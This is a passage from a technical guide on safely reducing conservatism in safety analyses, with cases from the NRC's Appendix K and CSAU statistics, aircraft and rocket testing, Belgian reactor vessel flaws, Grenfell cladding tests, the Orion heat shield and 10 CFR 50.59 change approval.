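By the 1980s, experiments had shown that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than Appendix K calculations predicted. Liang and colleagues cite a regulatory estimate that lowering the calculated peak by 100 °F could allow 10% more power. Boyack and colleagues list longer fuel cycles and more flexible operation among the other possible benefits.

In 1983, NRC staff proposed letting companies use statistical analysis to relax the conservatisms in their methods that Appendix K did not strictly require, according to the NRC's *Item C-4*. The staff later considered two ways to allow realistic models under the permanent rule. They could lower the 2,200 °F and 17% limits to leave room for uncertainty, or keep the limits and require operators to quantify the uncertainty.

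The 1988 rule kept the limits but let operators either continue to use Appendix K or submit a realistic analysis. Operators who submitted a realistic analysis had to include its quantified uncertainty when comparing the result with the limits. Lowering the limits would have been simpler, but it would have moved an unmeasured allowance from the calculation into the limits, where later analysts would have found it even harder to identify.

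### The CSAU procedure

To show that operators could meet this requirement, the NRC and its contractors developed CSAU, short for Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty. It has 14 steps:

- In steps 1–6, analysts choose the accident and the plant, rank the physical processes, freeze one version of the code and check from its documentation that it can represent the important processes.
- In steps 7–10, they compare the code with tests, using the same division into calculation cells as in the plant model, and measure its errors and how these change with scale.
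- In steps 11–14, they add the uncertainty in the reactor's initial state, vary the important inputs in plant calculations, combine the effects and state the total uncertainty.

Boyack and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a large pipe break in a Westinghouse reactor. For the peak temperature during blowdown, they varied seven inputs, including the fuel's heat conductivity and the flow rate through the break. They found no evidence in the literature for any particular distribution, so they treated every value in an input's range as equally likely. They used 184 calculated peak temperatures to fit response surfaces, which are formulas that approximate the code's output, and sampled each surface 50,000 times.

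Some errors did not fit into this scheme, either because the code had no model of the process or because varying it would have required too many resources. The team bounded these errors separately and added them as biases.

| | Blowdown | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value from sampling | 1,447 °F | 1,399 °F | 1,336 °F |
| Hottest fuel channel not modelled separately | +63 | +25 | −14 |
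| Nitrogen dissolved in the water | – | +18 | +18 |
| Heat-transfer formula wrongly coded | +47 | +84 | +160 |
| Steam obstructing the returning water | – | −9 | +106 |
| Emergency water lost through the break | – | −34 | −34 |
| **95% value with biases** | **1,557 °F** | **1,483 °F** | **1,572 °F** |

The final value is 628 °F below the limit, but it is 125 °F higher than the sampling alone suggested and occurs in a different phase of the accident. The largest bias came from an error in the code, which was meant to be realistic but implemented a heat-transfer formula non-conservatively. Appendix K's excess caution would have compensated for such an error without anyone noticing.

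The bias for lost emergency water shows why the procedure checks scale. TRAC overpredicted how much water reached the bottom of the vessel in small test rigs, which is optimistic, but underpredicted it at full scale. An analyst who had only the small tests would have corrected the plant result in the wrong direction.

Realistic methods took a lot of work to develop. According to Liang and colleagues, Westinghouse put about 50 person-years over ten years into its method for large breaks, which the NRC approved in 1995.

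### How many runs are enough

Fitting a response surface takes more runs as the number of uncertain inputs grows. Many analysts now use a rule based on Samuel Wilks's work, which requires the same number of runs however many inputs are uncertain. They run the code *n* times, drawing a random value for every uncertain input each time, and take the largest result as the bound.

Let T be the true 95th percentile, the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would not exceed. A random run has a 0.95 chance of staying below T, so the chance that all *n* independent runs stay below it is 0.95ⁿ. Only then is the largest result too low to be a valid bound. For 95% confidence, the analyst needs:

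1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

So *n* is 59. With 59 runs the confidence is 95.1%, and with 58 it is 94.9%.

The same formula applies to a series of independent tests with no failures. If 59 random cases all stay below the acceptance limit, the analyst can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all cases would. At the same confidence, raising that share to 99% takes 299 cases without a failure, and raising it to 99.9% takes 2,995.

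An analyst can also use the second-largest result. It is too low if no run exceeds T or if exactly one does, so the requirement becomes:

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 93. For the third-largest result it is 124.

More runs are worthwhile because they make the bound less conservative. If the calculated temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 °F and a standard deviation of 150 °F, the true 95th percentile is 1,447 °F. On average, the largest of 59 results would exceed that by about 100 °F, the second-largest of 93 by about 70 °F, and the third-largest of 124 by about 60 °F.

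Westinghouse's later method uses 124 runs because it has to bound peak temperature, local oxidation and core-wide oxidation together. It takes the largest result for each. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, in a margin assessment released by the NRC, points out that the third-largest result is enough if only one quantity matters. Where no plant-specific results were available, the group credited this change with a 23% reduction in oxidation. An operator who uses the third-largest result can no longer claim to have bounded all three quantities together with 95% confidence.

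### What the bound leaves out

A 95/95 bound covers only the variation that the analyst put into the runs. Every run uses the same code, so an error in the code shifts all the results. The wrongly coded formula in the CSAU demonstration would have lowered the calculated second reflood peak by about 160 °F whether the analyst made 59 runs or 59,000. Analysts have to find such errors by comparing the code's results with tests, and then add their effect to the bound.

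The input distributions can also be wrong. In the example with a standard deviation of 150 °F, suppose the inputs vary more than assumed, so that the true standard deviation is 200 °F. The true 95th percentile is then 1,529 °F. The largest of 59 runs drawn from the narrower distribution has only a 57% chance of reaching it, although the analyst would still report 95% confidence.

Repeated sampling weakens the claim too. If the true 95th percentile lies just above the acceptance limit, one set of 59 runs still has about a 5% chance of passing. An analyst who draws up to five sets and reports the first that passes has a 22% chance of getting a pass, which rises to 39% with up to ten sets. To prevent this, analysts should fix the number of runs, the rank and the random seed before they start. They should also count any run that crashes as exceeding the limit until they know otherwise, since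 a code may be most likely to crash under the most severe conditions.

### Replacing a single assumption

Better data can sometimes replace a worst-case assumption without a full statistical analysis. At Hanford, a US site that stores radioactive waste in tanks, analysts based accident doses on a "super tank" that combined the highest concentrations found across a group of tanks. *Conservatism Reduction, a Win-Win Safety and Operating Strategy* (Babad, Dukelow and colleagues, 2000) estimates that this overstated the consequences by more than a factor of ten. The remedy was to use the best available data on the tanks' contents, which had taken almost ten years of sampling and analysis to produce.

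Reducing Appendix K's 2% power allowance required only a better flow meter. Operators calculate a reactor's power from a heat balance, multiplying the flow of water into the steam generators by the heat each kilogram gains. Most plants measured this flow from the pressure drop across a narrowed section of pipe. Newer meters, which time ultrasonic pulses through the water, are more accurate.

Suppose a reactor has a licensed power of 3,400 MW, and a new meter reduces the uncertainty in its measured power to 0.6%.

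| | Old meter | New meter |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for measurement error | 2% | 0.6% |
| Licensed power | 3,400 MW | 3,447 MW |
| Power assumed in the accident analysis | 3,468 MW | 3,468 MW |

The operator gains 47 MW of heat, or about 1.4%, and the calculated peak cladding temperature does not change. But the actual peak in an accident would be about 20 °F higher, because the reactor runs at higher power and each 1% of power adds 15 °F.

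#### Finding out what the 2% was for

Before reducing the allowance, the NRC had to know what it covered. The 1974 text required 102% power "to allow for such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which implied there might be others. NRC staff searched the record of the original hearings and found no basis for the number. An earlier draft of the rule had mentioned only instrumentation error, and the staff could not determine when or why the wording had changed. The companies that commented on the proposal did not identify any other uncertainty either. The Commission concluded that the 2% had covered only uncertainty in measuring power.

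This was a reasonable inference, but not proof. The NRC also relied on the large conservatisms remaining elsewhere in Appendix K and on the small effect of power on temperature. An analyst who finds an unexplained 2% margin in a method without these features would need stronger evidence.

#### The change in 2000

One operator had already obtained an exemption for its Comanche Peak plant in Texas, and in September 1999 the NRC allowed Unit 2 to raise its power by 1% (Travers, 2000, *Final Rule*). More requests were likely, so the NRC decided to change the rule. *Rulemaking Plan* (Travers, 1999) sets out four options. Making every operator justify its own allowance would have burdened those who wanted no change. Removing the 2% allowance altogether would have required a costly general safety demonstration, and revising all of Appendix K would have taken too long. The staff preferred the fourth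 option, which let each operator either keep the 2% or justify a smaller figure.

The new rule took effect on 31 July 2000. It refers only to "instrumentation error" and lets the operator assume a lower power, but not below the licensed power, if the operator demonstrates that the assumed value covers the error in measuring power.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, suggested that an operator whose measurement error was above 2% could offset the excess against other conservatisms in Appendix K. The NRC refused to let operators apply Appendix K "piecemeal", and told those who wanted credit for other conservatisms to develop a full best-estimate method. Its refusal prevents an operator from counting the same unmeasured margin several times.

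The institute also argued that a lower chance of exceeding the analysed power improved safety. The NRC did not accept this for plants that used the change to raise their power, because other effects of higher power might slightly reduce the overall margin.

The smaller allowance is valid only while the better measurement is available. If the ultrasonic meter in the example failed and the operators went back to a meter with 2% uncertainty, they would have to reduce power to 3,400 MW. Other safety analyses had also assumed 102% power, so the NRC expected operators to check that they were still suitable at the higher power.

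### Pressurised thermal shock

Inspections can serve the same purpose as the flow meter. In a pressurised thermal shock, cold emergency water chills the steel wall of a reactor vessel while the pressure inside is high. Years of neutron radiation make the steel more brittle, so the shock could cause a flaw in it to grow into a crack through the wall.

The original screening rule, 10 CFR 50.61, limits the steel's reference temperature, an index that rises as the steel becomes more brittle. The limit is 270 °F for plates, forgings and axial welds (those running along the vessel), and 300 °F for circumferential welds. The analysis behind these limits placed all flaws on the inner surface, where they do most harm. It assumed that the whole vessel was made of its most brittle material and had received the peak radiation dose. It also grouped many accidents into a few severe ones and took little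 account of operators' responses.

The NRC replaced these assumptions with a probabilistic analysis that used mapped radiation doses, more detailed accident sequences and flaw data from vessels that researchers had cut up. Most of the flaws they found were small and buried in the steel. In 2010, the NRC issued an alternative rule, 10 CFR 50.61a. For vessel walls up to 9.5 inches thick, its limits are 269 °F for axial welds, 356 °F for plates and 312 °F for circumferential welds. It also limits the sum of the axial-weld and plate values to 538 °F.

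The limit for axial welds seems not to have moved, but the two rules compare different quantities with it. The original rule adds a margin to the estimated reference temperature, typically 56 °F for a weld whose initial value engineers had measured. A weld with an estimate of 240 °F would therefore count as 296 °F and fail. The alternative rule adds no such margin, so the same estimate would pass. (In practice the estimate would also change a little, because the alternative rule uses a newer formula for embrittlement.)

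The new flaw data came from only a few vessels, so an operator who wants to use the new limits must show that its own vessel is similar. It must inspect the welds around the core with a qualified ultrasonic method and compare the number and size of the flaws with tables in the rule. If the flaws are too many or too large, the operator must show by a separate analysis that the frequency of a crack through the wall stays below one in a million per year. It must also check the embrittlement formula against steel samples from its surveillance programme.

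### Optimism in the limit

The 1988 rule kept the existing cladding limits of 2,200 °F and 17% oxidation, and the oxidation limit later turned out to be optimistic. Regulators had derived both limits from experiments on fresh cladding, and nobody had validated them for cladding that had spent years in a reactor. Tests at Argonne National Laboratory showed that cladding absorbs hydrogen as it corrodes in normal operation. The hydrogen lets more oxygen into the metal during an accident, so the cladding becomes brittle before oxidation reaches 17%.

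In August 2009, the NRC announced that it was considering an oxidation limit that would fall as the hydrogen content rose. The owners' group then checked whether operating plants would meet such a limit. Most met it without changes to their analyses. For the others, the group took credit for known conservatisms in the calculations. For example, changing from Appendix K to a realistic method reduced the calculated oxidation by about 60%.

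Suppose, for illustration, that a plant's calculated oxidation under Appendix K is 12% and the new limit for its most hydrogen-rich cladding is 8%. The plant would fail, but if a realistic method reduced the calculated oxidation by 60%, to 4.8%, it would pass. The conservatism in the Appendix K calculation would have compensated for optimism in the old limit. If the operator had already adopted a realistic method and used the extra margin to raise power, that conservatism would no longer be there to compensate.

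The group stopped making adjustments as soon as a set of plants passed. As it correctly noted, this understates the plants' margin, but stopping there also means the assessment does not show how much conservatism remained. The NRC published a proposed rule with hydrogen-dependent limits in 2014, and later began separate work on rules for fuel with higher enrichment, which can stay in the reactor longer. An analyst should check which limits are in force, and which fuel they cover, before deciding how much conservatism to remove.

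### The steps in order

1. List the prescribed and chosen assumptions, with the direction of each, and find every other analysis that relies on them.
2. Find out what each assumption was meant to cover. If the records do not show this, ask what else it might be covering and look for evidence.
3. If better data can replace a single assumption, as with the flow meter, make that change alone and leave the others as they are.
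4. Otherwise, freeze the method, compare it with tests at several scales and record its biases, including the unfavourable ones.
5. Set the range and distribution of each uncertain input from data. Where there are none, use a wide range and test how much the result depends on it.
6. Fix the number of runs and the rank of the result before starting, for example the largest of 59 or the second-largest of 93.
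7. Add the biases to the bound, and check every phase of the accident, since the highest peak may have moved.
8. Search for optimisms that the old conservatism had been covering. Look for errors in the code, processes it omits, inputs that nobody has measured and acceptance limits based on unrepresentative tests. Correct them or add an allowance before using any of the new margin.
9. Write down the conditions that keep the new result valid, such as a working meter or a clean inspection, and what the operator must do if one of them fails.

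## Choosing between a new analysis and a new test

When a safety analysis gives a failing or doubtful result, engineers can redo the analysis or run a test. Reanalysis is usually quicker and cheaper, so most people try it first. Engineers should reanalyse when they are unsure about known inputs, such as the contents of a waste tank, and the case is within the method's tested range. They should test when they doubt the model itself, when nobody has measured a material under the relevant conditions, or when there may be a failure mode that nobody has identified.

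A reanalysis normally reuses the equations of the first analysis, including whatever they leave out. Better inputs can't reveal a missing process.

### A worked decision

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that an installed part is too weak. Costs are illustrative and in millions. Strengthening the part costs 10. A test that always gives the right answer costs 2. A reanalysis costs 0.2, but it rejects 5% of sound parts and passes 40% of weak ones. A weak part left in service will fail, which costs 500.

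- Accepting the part has an expected cost of 0.05 × 500 = 25.
- Strengthening it without further study costs 10.
- Testing it, and strengthening it only if it is weak, costs 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5.
- Reanalysing it costs 0.2 to begin with. The chance that the part fails the reanalysis is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0775, which adds 0.8 for strengthening. The chance that a weak part passes is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, which adds 10 for failures. The total is 11.0.

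| Choice | If failure costs 500 | If failure costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 25 | 2.5 |
| Strengthen | 10 | 10 |
| Test | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reanalyse | 11.0 | 2.0 |

With a failure cost of 500, reanalyzing the part first costs more on average than strengthening it straight away. A pass only lowers the chance that the part is weak from 5% to 2.2%, which leaves an expected loss of 10.8, more than the 10 it would cost to strengthen the part. If no test were available, the engineer should therefore strengthen it even after a pass, so the reanalysis would cost 0.2 without being able to change the decision.

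With a failure cost of 50, the reanalysis is the cheapest choice, and it remains so for failure costs between about 33 and 76. The engineer should accept the part below that range and test above it.

The result depends most on how often the reanalysis passes a weak part. At a failure cost of 500, reanalysis has a lower expected cost than the test only if it passes fewer than about 5% of weak parts. If the doubt concerns an input that someone can look up or measure, a rate of 2% might be realistic, and the expected cost of reanalysing falls to 1.7. If the doubt concerns the model, even 40% may be too low. Engineers rarely know this rate exactly, but they can often judge whether it is nearer to 2% or 40%.

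The two options can also be combined. A part that fails the reanalysis still has a 61% chance of being sound, because sound parts are much more common than weak ones. If failure costs 50, testing that part before strengthening it reduces the expected cost from 2.0 to 1.7. But this test doesn't catch weak parts that passed the reanalysis.

Real tests seldom settle the question with certainty. If the test missed 10% of weak parts, its expected cost at the higher failure cost would double to about 5, which is still less than half the expected cost of the reanalysis. Expected cost is also an incomplete guide when lives are at stake. The reanalysis leaves a 2% chance of a weak part in service, and a regulator may reject that risk however low the expected cost is.

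### The rule for aircraft structures

US law makes a similar distinction for airliners. Under 14 CFR 25.307, a manufacturer must show that the structure is strong enough in every critical loading condition. It may rely on structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that type of structure. Otherwise it must test the structure at loads high enough to verify its behavior up to the required strength. The structure must carry the limit load, the highest expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry the ultimate load, normally 1.5 times the limit load, for at least three seconds.

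Under the rule, a method counts as reliable only for particular types of structure. For example, a formula's fifty years of success on riveted aluminium panels does not establish that it is reliable for bonded carbon fibre. European guidance on the equivalent rule distinguishes new structures, which need the most testing, from those that closely resemble a tested design.

In *Smarter Testing Through Simulation for Efficient Design and Attainment of Regulatory Compliance*, Chisholm, Chapman and colleagues describe how Boeing applies the principle. Most of Boeing's validated methods cover only certain regions of the design space, so a new material or layout requires more tests. Engineers test small samples of material first, then joints and panels, and finally full-size structures. The tests in the middle typically account for more than half the cost, and they come late, when unexpected problems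 are expensive to fix.

Boeing wants to run fewer of these tests, which is a reason to read its case with some care. It proposes to simulate first and aim each test at a particular failure mode. Engineers would replace a complicated test with a simpler one only if the part still failed in the same way. Chisholm and colleagues note that this does not yet work for metal parts made by 3D printing. These may contain randomly scattered defects too small to detect, so cracks can start away from where the calculated stress is highest. No traditional validated method covers the irregular shapes of many such parts.

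Simulation can also show which test an aircraft is likely to fail. Mukhopadhaya (2022), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases*, simulated a certification manoeuvre hundreds of times, varying the aerodynamic data slightly each time to represent errors in the data sources, and estimated the aircraft's likelihood of passing. A manufacturer could use such an estimate to fix a weak design before building a prototype.

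Full-size tests matter even when a manufacturer has excellent models. In February 2006, the test wing of the Airbus A380 broke at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load, just short of the target of 1.5. The prediction was within about 3%, which is very good for so large a structure, but the wing still needed reinforcement.

### Buckling rockets

A thin-walled cylinder under compression, such as a rocket's fuel tank, can buckle suddenly. Theory gives the buckling stress of a perfect cylinder as about 0.6 Et/R, where E is the stiffness of the material, t the wall thickness and R the radius. Real cylinders buckle at much lower loads because of small dents and waves in their walls. In the 1960s, NASA collected test results and recommended multiplying the theoretical load by a "knockdown factor" drawn near the bottom of the data. For plain cylinders, its design monograph SP-8007 gives this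 factor as:

γ = 1 − 0.901 (1 − exp(−√(R/t) / 16))

An aluminium cylinder 8.4 m across with a 4.2 mm wall has a radius-to-thickness ratio (R/t) of 1,000. In theory it can carry about 476 tonnes. The knockdown factor is 0.22, so a designer may count on only 107 tonnes.

No one could tell how much of this reduction a modern tank needed, because most of the old specimens were small laboratory cylinders, made by other methods and held differently at the ends. The unneeded part of the reduction was hidden conservatism. A reanalysis with the same formula could not have measured it, because the effect of imperfections on the strength of a full-size welded tank was uncertain.

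NASA therefore loaded two aluminium-lithium cylinders, each 27.5 feet (8.4 m) across, until they buckled, in 2011 and 2013. It had already tested cylinders 8 feet across. Engineers measured the shape of the walls beforehand and included it in detailed computer models, so they could check the models against the test results. NASA could then use the models to derive less conservative factors for designs it had not tested. It issued a revised SP-8007 in 2020.

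If tests and models justified raising γ from 0.22 to 0.35 (an illustrative change), the wall could be about 20% thinner, because the buckling load of a plain cylinder is proportional to γt². The new factor would apply only to tanks with similar construction and equally good control of their shape. A manufacturer whose welding left deeper dents would have to use the old factor or take new measurements.

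### Doel 3 and Tihange 2

In the summer of 2012, ultrasonic inspections found about 8,000 flaws in the steel reactor vessel at Doel 3 in Belgium, and then about 2,000 at Tihange 2. The operator, Electrabel, attributed them to hydrogen trapped in the steel when the manufacturer forged the vessels in the 1970s. The flaws lay almost parallel to the surface, which makes them less dangerous under pressure than cracks running through the wall. Electrabel calculated that the vessels were still strong enough.

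These calculations depended on the toughness of the steel after decades of neutron radiation. Standard formulas predict how much toughness a vessel loses, but engineers had derived them from sound steel. No one had irradiated steel with this kind of flaw and then measured its toughness. The Belgian nuclear regulator, FANC, allowed both reactors to restart in mid-2013 but required Electrabel to carry out such tests.

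Electrabel had no spare piece of either vessel, so it used a block from a rejected French steam generator part with similar flaws. Researchers irradiated samples in a test reactor at Mol. In March 2014 the results showed that the steel had become considerably more brittle than the formulas predicted, and Electrabel shut both reactors down again.

Further tests included some on German steel with hydrogen flaws, which did not show the same effect. This suggested that the French block was unusual and that the flaws had not caused the effect. Electrabel still added the extra embrittlement to its calculations, because it could not rule out that its own vessels would behave like the French block. Meanwhile, tests had shown that the ultrasonic method missed some flaws at the settings used. With more sensitive settings, the number of flaws detected rose to 13,047 at Doel 3 and 3,149 at Tihange 2.

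FANC allowed the reactors to restart in November 2015. The tests had confirmed the operator's overall conclusion, but they also showed that its analysis had overestimated the toughness of the steel and underestimated the number of flaws. A more refined stress calculation in 2012 would not have revealed either error. The weak point in the regulator's approach was that the reactors ran for about nine months before the tests produced their first surprising result.

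### Cladding on tall buildings

English law requires external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Before 2018, official guidance offered two main ways to comply for buildings over 18 m. Builders could choose materials that met limits on combustibility, or they could pass BS 8414, a large test in which a fire burns at the foot of a mock-up wall at least 8 m high. In 2014 the Building Control Alliance, a group of building inspection bodies, described a third way for walls that had not been tested. A fire specialist could write a desktop assessment, which used tests of other walls to give an opinion on whether the wall would pass.

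After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in June 2017, the government commissioned seven BS 8414 tests of walls with aluminium composite panels. The walls differed in their panel cores and insulation.

| Panel core | Insulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene | Polyisocyanurate foam | Fail |
| Polyethylene | Stone wool | Fail |
| Fire-retardant | Polyisocyanurate foam | Fail |
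| Fire-retardant | Phenolic foam | Fail |
| Fire-retardant | Stone wool | Pass |
| Limited combustibility | Polyisocyanurate foam | Pass |
| Limited combustibility | Stone wool | Pass |

The fire-retardant panel passed with stone wool but failed with both foams. Polyisocyanurate foam passed behind one panel but failed behind two others. An assessor who had seen only the fifth and sixth tests might reasonably have judged the fire-retardant panel and the polyisocyanurate foam acceptable and approved the two together, a combination that failed (third row). Fire spread depends on how the parts of a wall interact, so results for one combination may not carry over to another.

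The evidence behind an assessment could also be misleading. In 2014 Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, passed a BS 8414 test with fire-resisting boards in the wall, but its published description left the boards out. An assessor who relied on that description would have credited the insulation with protection that the boards provided.

In December 2018, the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 m, with some exceptions. On those buildings, neither an assessment nor a successful test can now justify combustible cladding. For other buildings, revised guidance restricted assessments to cases with relevant test evidence. The Grenfell Inquiry's final report (2024) advised caution even with BS 9414, a later standard for extending BS 8414 results to untested walls, and said the government should make clear that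 the standard is no substitute for an assessment by a qualified fire engineer. The report also called for new test methods, because engineers often lack the information to judge whether a wall suits a building's evacuation plan.

### Orion's heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule returns from the Moon at nearly 25,000 miles per hour. Its heat shield, 16.5 feet (5 m) across, is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it heats up. In an earlier version, workers filled 320,000 honeycomb cells with Avcoat by hand. When NASA switched to solid blocks, it ran more than 30 tests to check whether the blocks would disturb the airflow and create hot spots. In total, engineers ran more than 1,000 tests in arc jets, which blast samples with electrically heated gas, before Orion's first flight around the Moon. NASA still made certifying the shield a primary goal of that flight.

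The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) reports that charred Avcoat broke off in more than 100 places during the uncrewed Artemis I mission in late 2022. Nobody had predicted this, and although the cabin stayed comfortable, the debris could have damaged a parachute.

#### Why the tests missed it

Artemis I used a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then makes its final descent. NASA traced the heat shield damage to gas that forms inside Avcoat, the shield's material, as it heats. Between the two dips, the surface received less heat, so the porous char that lets gas escape formed more slowly, but the hot material underneath kept producing gas. The trapped gas cracked the outer layer.

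NASA had simulated the skip on the ground before the flight, but at much higher heating rates. The stronger heating produced porous char, which let the gas out. Stronger heating makes a test more severe for many failures, but it made this one less likely. A thousand tests gave little protection because the ones that simulated the skip did not reproduce the conditions that caused the damage.

#### The case for flying

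The heat shield for the crewed Artemis II mission was already on the capsule. Replacing it would have delayed the mission by 18 months or more, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*. NASA therefore had to decide whether analysis and ground tests could justify flying with it.

Investigators took about 200 samples from the Artemis I heat shield and ran 121 thermal tests. Their best evidence came from the flight itself, where the few areas of the shield that happened to be permeable did not crack. Upgraded arc-jet equipment then reproduced the flight conditions more closely, and the team compared permeable and impermeable Avcoat in a single test block. An independent review team agreed with NASA about the cause.

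According to The Space Review, Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, told reporters that engineers could change either the material or the environment. NASA chose to change the material for later missions and the environment for Artemis II. The new trajectory had a shorter skip and higher sustained heating, which engineers expected to keep the char porous. In effect, this moved the flight closer to the conditions in which the older ground tests had gone well, but it also made the capsule less able to fly around bad weather.

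The Inspector General had warned that a new trajectory could worsen the char loss or introduce new failures, and that ground tests cannot reproduce the exact temperatures and speeds of re-entry. Another reason for doubt was that the Artemis II shield was even less permeable than the first one. NASA had made it that way so that the bond between shield and capsule would be easier to test, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*.

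#### The critics

The most prominent critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), he objects to NASA's Crack Indicator Tool, a simplified model calibrated on samples 4 to 6 inches wide. He says the tool can flag conditions in which a crack might start, but can't predict how cracks grow or when pieces break away. It also models only heating, and omits vibration, air pressure and moisture absorbed on the launch pad. He argues that NASA could not call the tool's results conservative, because nobody had compared them with the failure that mattered. He likens the tool to Crater, the equation engineers used to assess Columbia's foam strike, which was far outside the equation's tested range.

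Camarda also argues that changing the trajectory was the wrong remedy. He reads NASA's data as showing that 40–45% of the medium and large pieces came off during the first dip, before the skip could have trapped any gas. According to Scientific American, he would have flown the new trajectory without a crew first, but Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who took part in the review of the Artemis I shield, thought NASA had done enough.

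If his description is accurate, his criticism of the tool is strong, because a method calibrated on small flat samples has not been shown to be accurate for a large curved shield. His criticism of the whole decision is weaker, because NASA also relied on the permeable areas of the first shield and on tests that reproduced the cracking. But none of this tested a complete shield on the new trajectory. Only a flight could do that, and the flight carried four people.

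#### What the flight showed

Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. Its entry speed was within one mile per hour of the prediction, according to NASA, so the heat shield faced the conditions engineers had planned for. In October, NASA (2026) reported nine places where char had broken off, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and said the analysis was continuing.

This is good evidence that the new trajectory worked. If it had prevented only the losses after the first dip, Camarda's figures would imply 41 to 46 damaged places. The shield had far fewer, even though it was less permeable than the first shield. The comparison is rough because Camarda's percentages count larger pieces, while NASA counted locations.

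The flight is weaker evidence about the crack tool and the remaining risk. The tool may have been accurate, or the new trajectory may have been mild enough that the tool's errors didn't matter. One successful flight is also very little evidence about rare failures. With 95% confidence, the formula for tests without failures rules out only a failure probability above 95%. The drop from 103 places to nine is more informative than the safe landing because it measures the process NASA was trying to control.

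### Dropping crack inspections

Engineers can also ask whether they may stop testing. NASA's standard for fracture control requires inspections for cracks in critical spaceflight parts, using methods such as ultrasound that do not damage them. Analysts must show that any crack too small for the inspection to find will not grow to failure during the part's life. Inspections are slow and expensive, and NASA's *NESC Develops Method for Estimating Risk When Reducing NDE* describes an attempt to calculate the risk of dropping some of them. (NESC is the agency's engineering and safety centre, and NDE means non-destructive evaluation.)

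The chance that a crack causes a failure is the product of three probabilities:

P(failure) = P(crack exists) × P(inspection misses it) × P(it causes failure)

Without an inspection, the second probability becomes 1, so the risk depends on how often dangerous cracks exist. The engineers estimated this from three years of records, in which 33,630 bolt-hole inspections had found six crack-like features, a rate of 0.018% per hole. Allowing for the small number of finds, they calculated a 95% upper bound of 0.04%.

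They then assumed that every detectable crack would cause a failure, because the records did not give crack sizes. This is conservative, since an adequate inspection finds cracks well before they are large enough to be dangerous. (NASA's article reverses the inequality between the detectable and dangerous sizes, which would make the assumption optimistic.) The resulting reliability is at least 0.9996 per hole, or 3.4 "nines".

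More inspections would help only a little. With about 100,000 inspections and the same rate of finds, the reliability would rise to 3.5 nines. Even unlimited inspections could not raise it to four nines, because the observed rate alone corresponds to 3.75. Recording the size of each crack would help more, because analysts could then exclude the harmless ones.

The figure of 3.4 nines also applies only to a single hole. If a part had 25 similar holes, any of which could cause it to fail, the upper bound on its probability of failure would be 1 − 0.9996²⁵, or about 1%. That is two nines, a level NASA would regard as a significant increase in risk for human spaceflight. Applying the 3.4 nines to the whole part would understate its risk by a factor of about 25.

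NASA offers the method as one input to a decision by its fracture control board. ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware* says the method should inform existing practice, not replace it. The method fits the rule for reanalysis fairly well, because the failure mode is known and the uncertainty is about a rate that past inspections have measured. But the rate is valid only while the manufacturing process stays the same, and analysts who combine data from different parts must show that the parts are alike.

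NASA therefore requires continued monitoring of the process, which is difficult once the inspections stop. Even if a change at the factory made cracks ten times as common, staff would need to inspect about 1,700 holes for a 95% chance of finding at least one crack.

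## Getting a less conservative method approved and tracking the margin it uses

When a new analysis shows that an old method was too cautious, the operator can't always start using the new result. The old method is usually part of the documents the regulator relied on to license the plant, so the regulator may have to approve its replacement. The operator also needs to record how it has used the margin it gained, or later engineers may use the same margin again.

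### The US rule on changing a method

Since 1962, 10 CFR 50.59 has let US nuclear plant operators make some changes without prior NRC approval. The regulation covers calculations as well as equipment, because each plant's safety analysis report describes both. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), written for operators, explains that the rule only determines whether the NRC must review a change. The operator has to establish separately that the change is safe.

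Before 1999, operators needed approval for any change that reduced "the margin of safety as defined in the basis for any technical specification". They and the NRC disagreed about what this meant, and NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) replaced it with more specific criteria. One requires approval if a change would take a result past the design limit for the fuel cladding, the reactor coolant system or the containment building. Another requires approval for a "departure" from a method in the safety analysis report. To avoid a departure, the operator has two options:

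- It can change an element of the existing method, provided that the results are "conservative or essentially the same".
- It can switch to another method, provided that the NRC has already approved that method for the intended application.

"Conservative" is used unexpectedly here, to describe a change to a method that moves the calculated result closer to the design limit. In the Nuclear Energy Institute's example, a containment building has a design limit of 50 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), and the calculated peak pressure in an accident is 45 psig. If the operator changes an element of the method and the result rises to 48 psig, the change is conservative and needs no approval. If the result falls to 40 psig, the change is non-conservative and the NRC must review it.

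To see why, suppose the operator lowered the calculated peak to 40 psig by changing the method, and then modified the plant in a way that added 8 psi. The new method would give 48 psig, which is under the limit, but the old method would have given 53 psig, so the modification would pass only because the method had changed. Without approval, operators may therefore use up existing margin if they meet the other criteria, but they may not create more by recalculating.

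The comparison does not show which calculation is more accurate. If the real peak would be 35 psig, the change to 40 psig needs a review even though it makes the method more accurate, while the change to 48 psig makes it less accurate and needs no review. An operator who removes hidden conservatism from a method should expect to need approval, however good the evidence is.

The table applies the rule to several changes, assuming that they meet all the other criteria.

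| Change to the containment analysis | Calculated peak | Prior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Element changed | 45 → 48 psig | No |
| Element changed, difference within the analysis's margin of error | 45 → 44.9 psig | No |
| Element changed | 45 → 40 psig | Yes |
| Switch to a method approved for this application | 45 → 40 psig | No |
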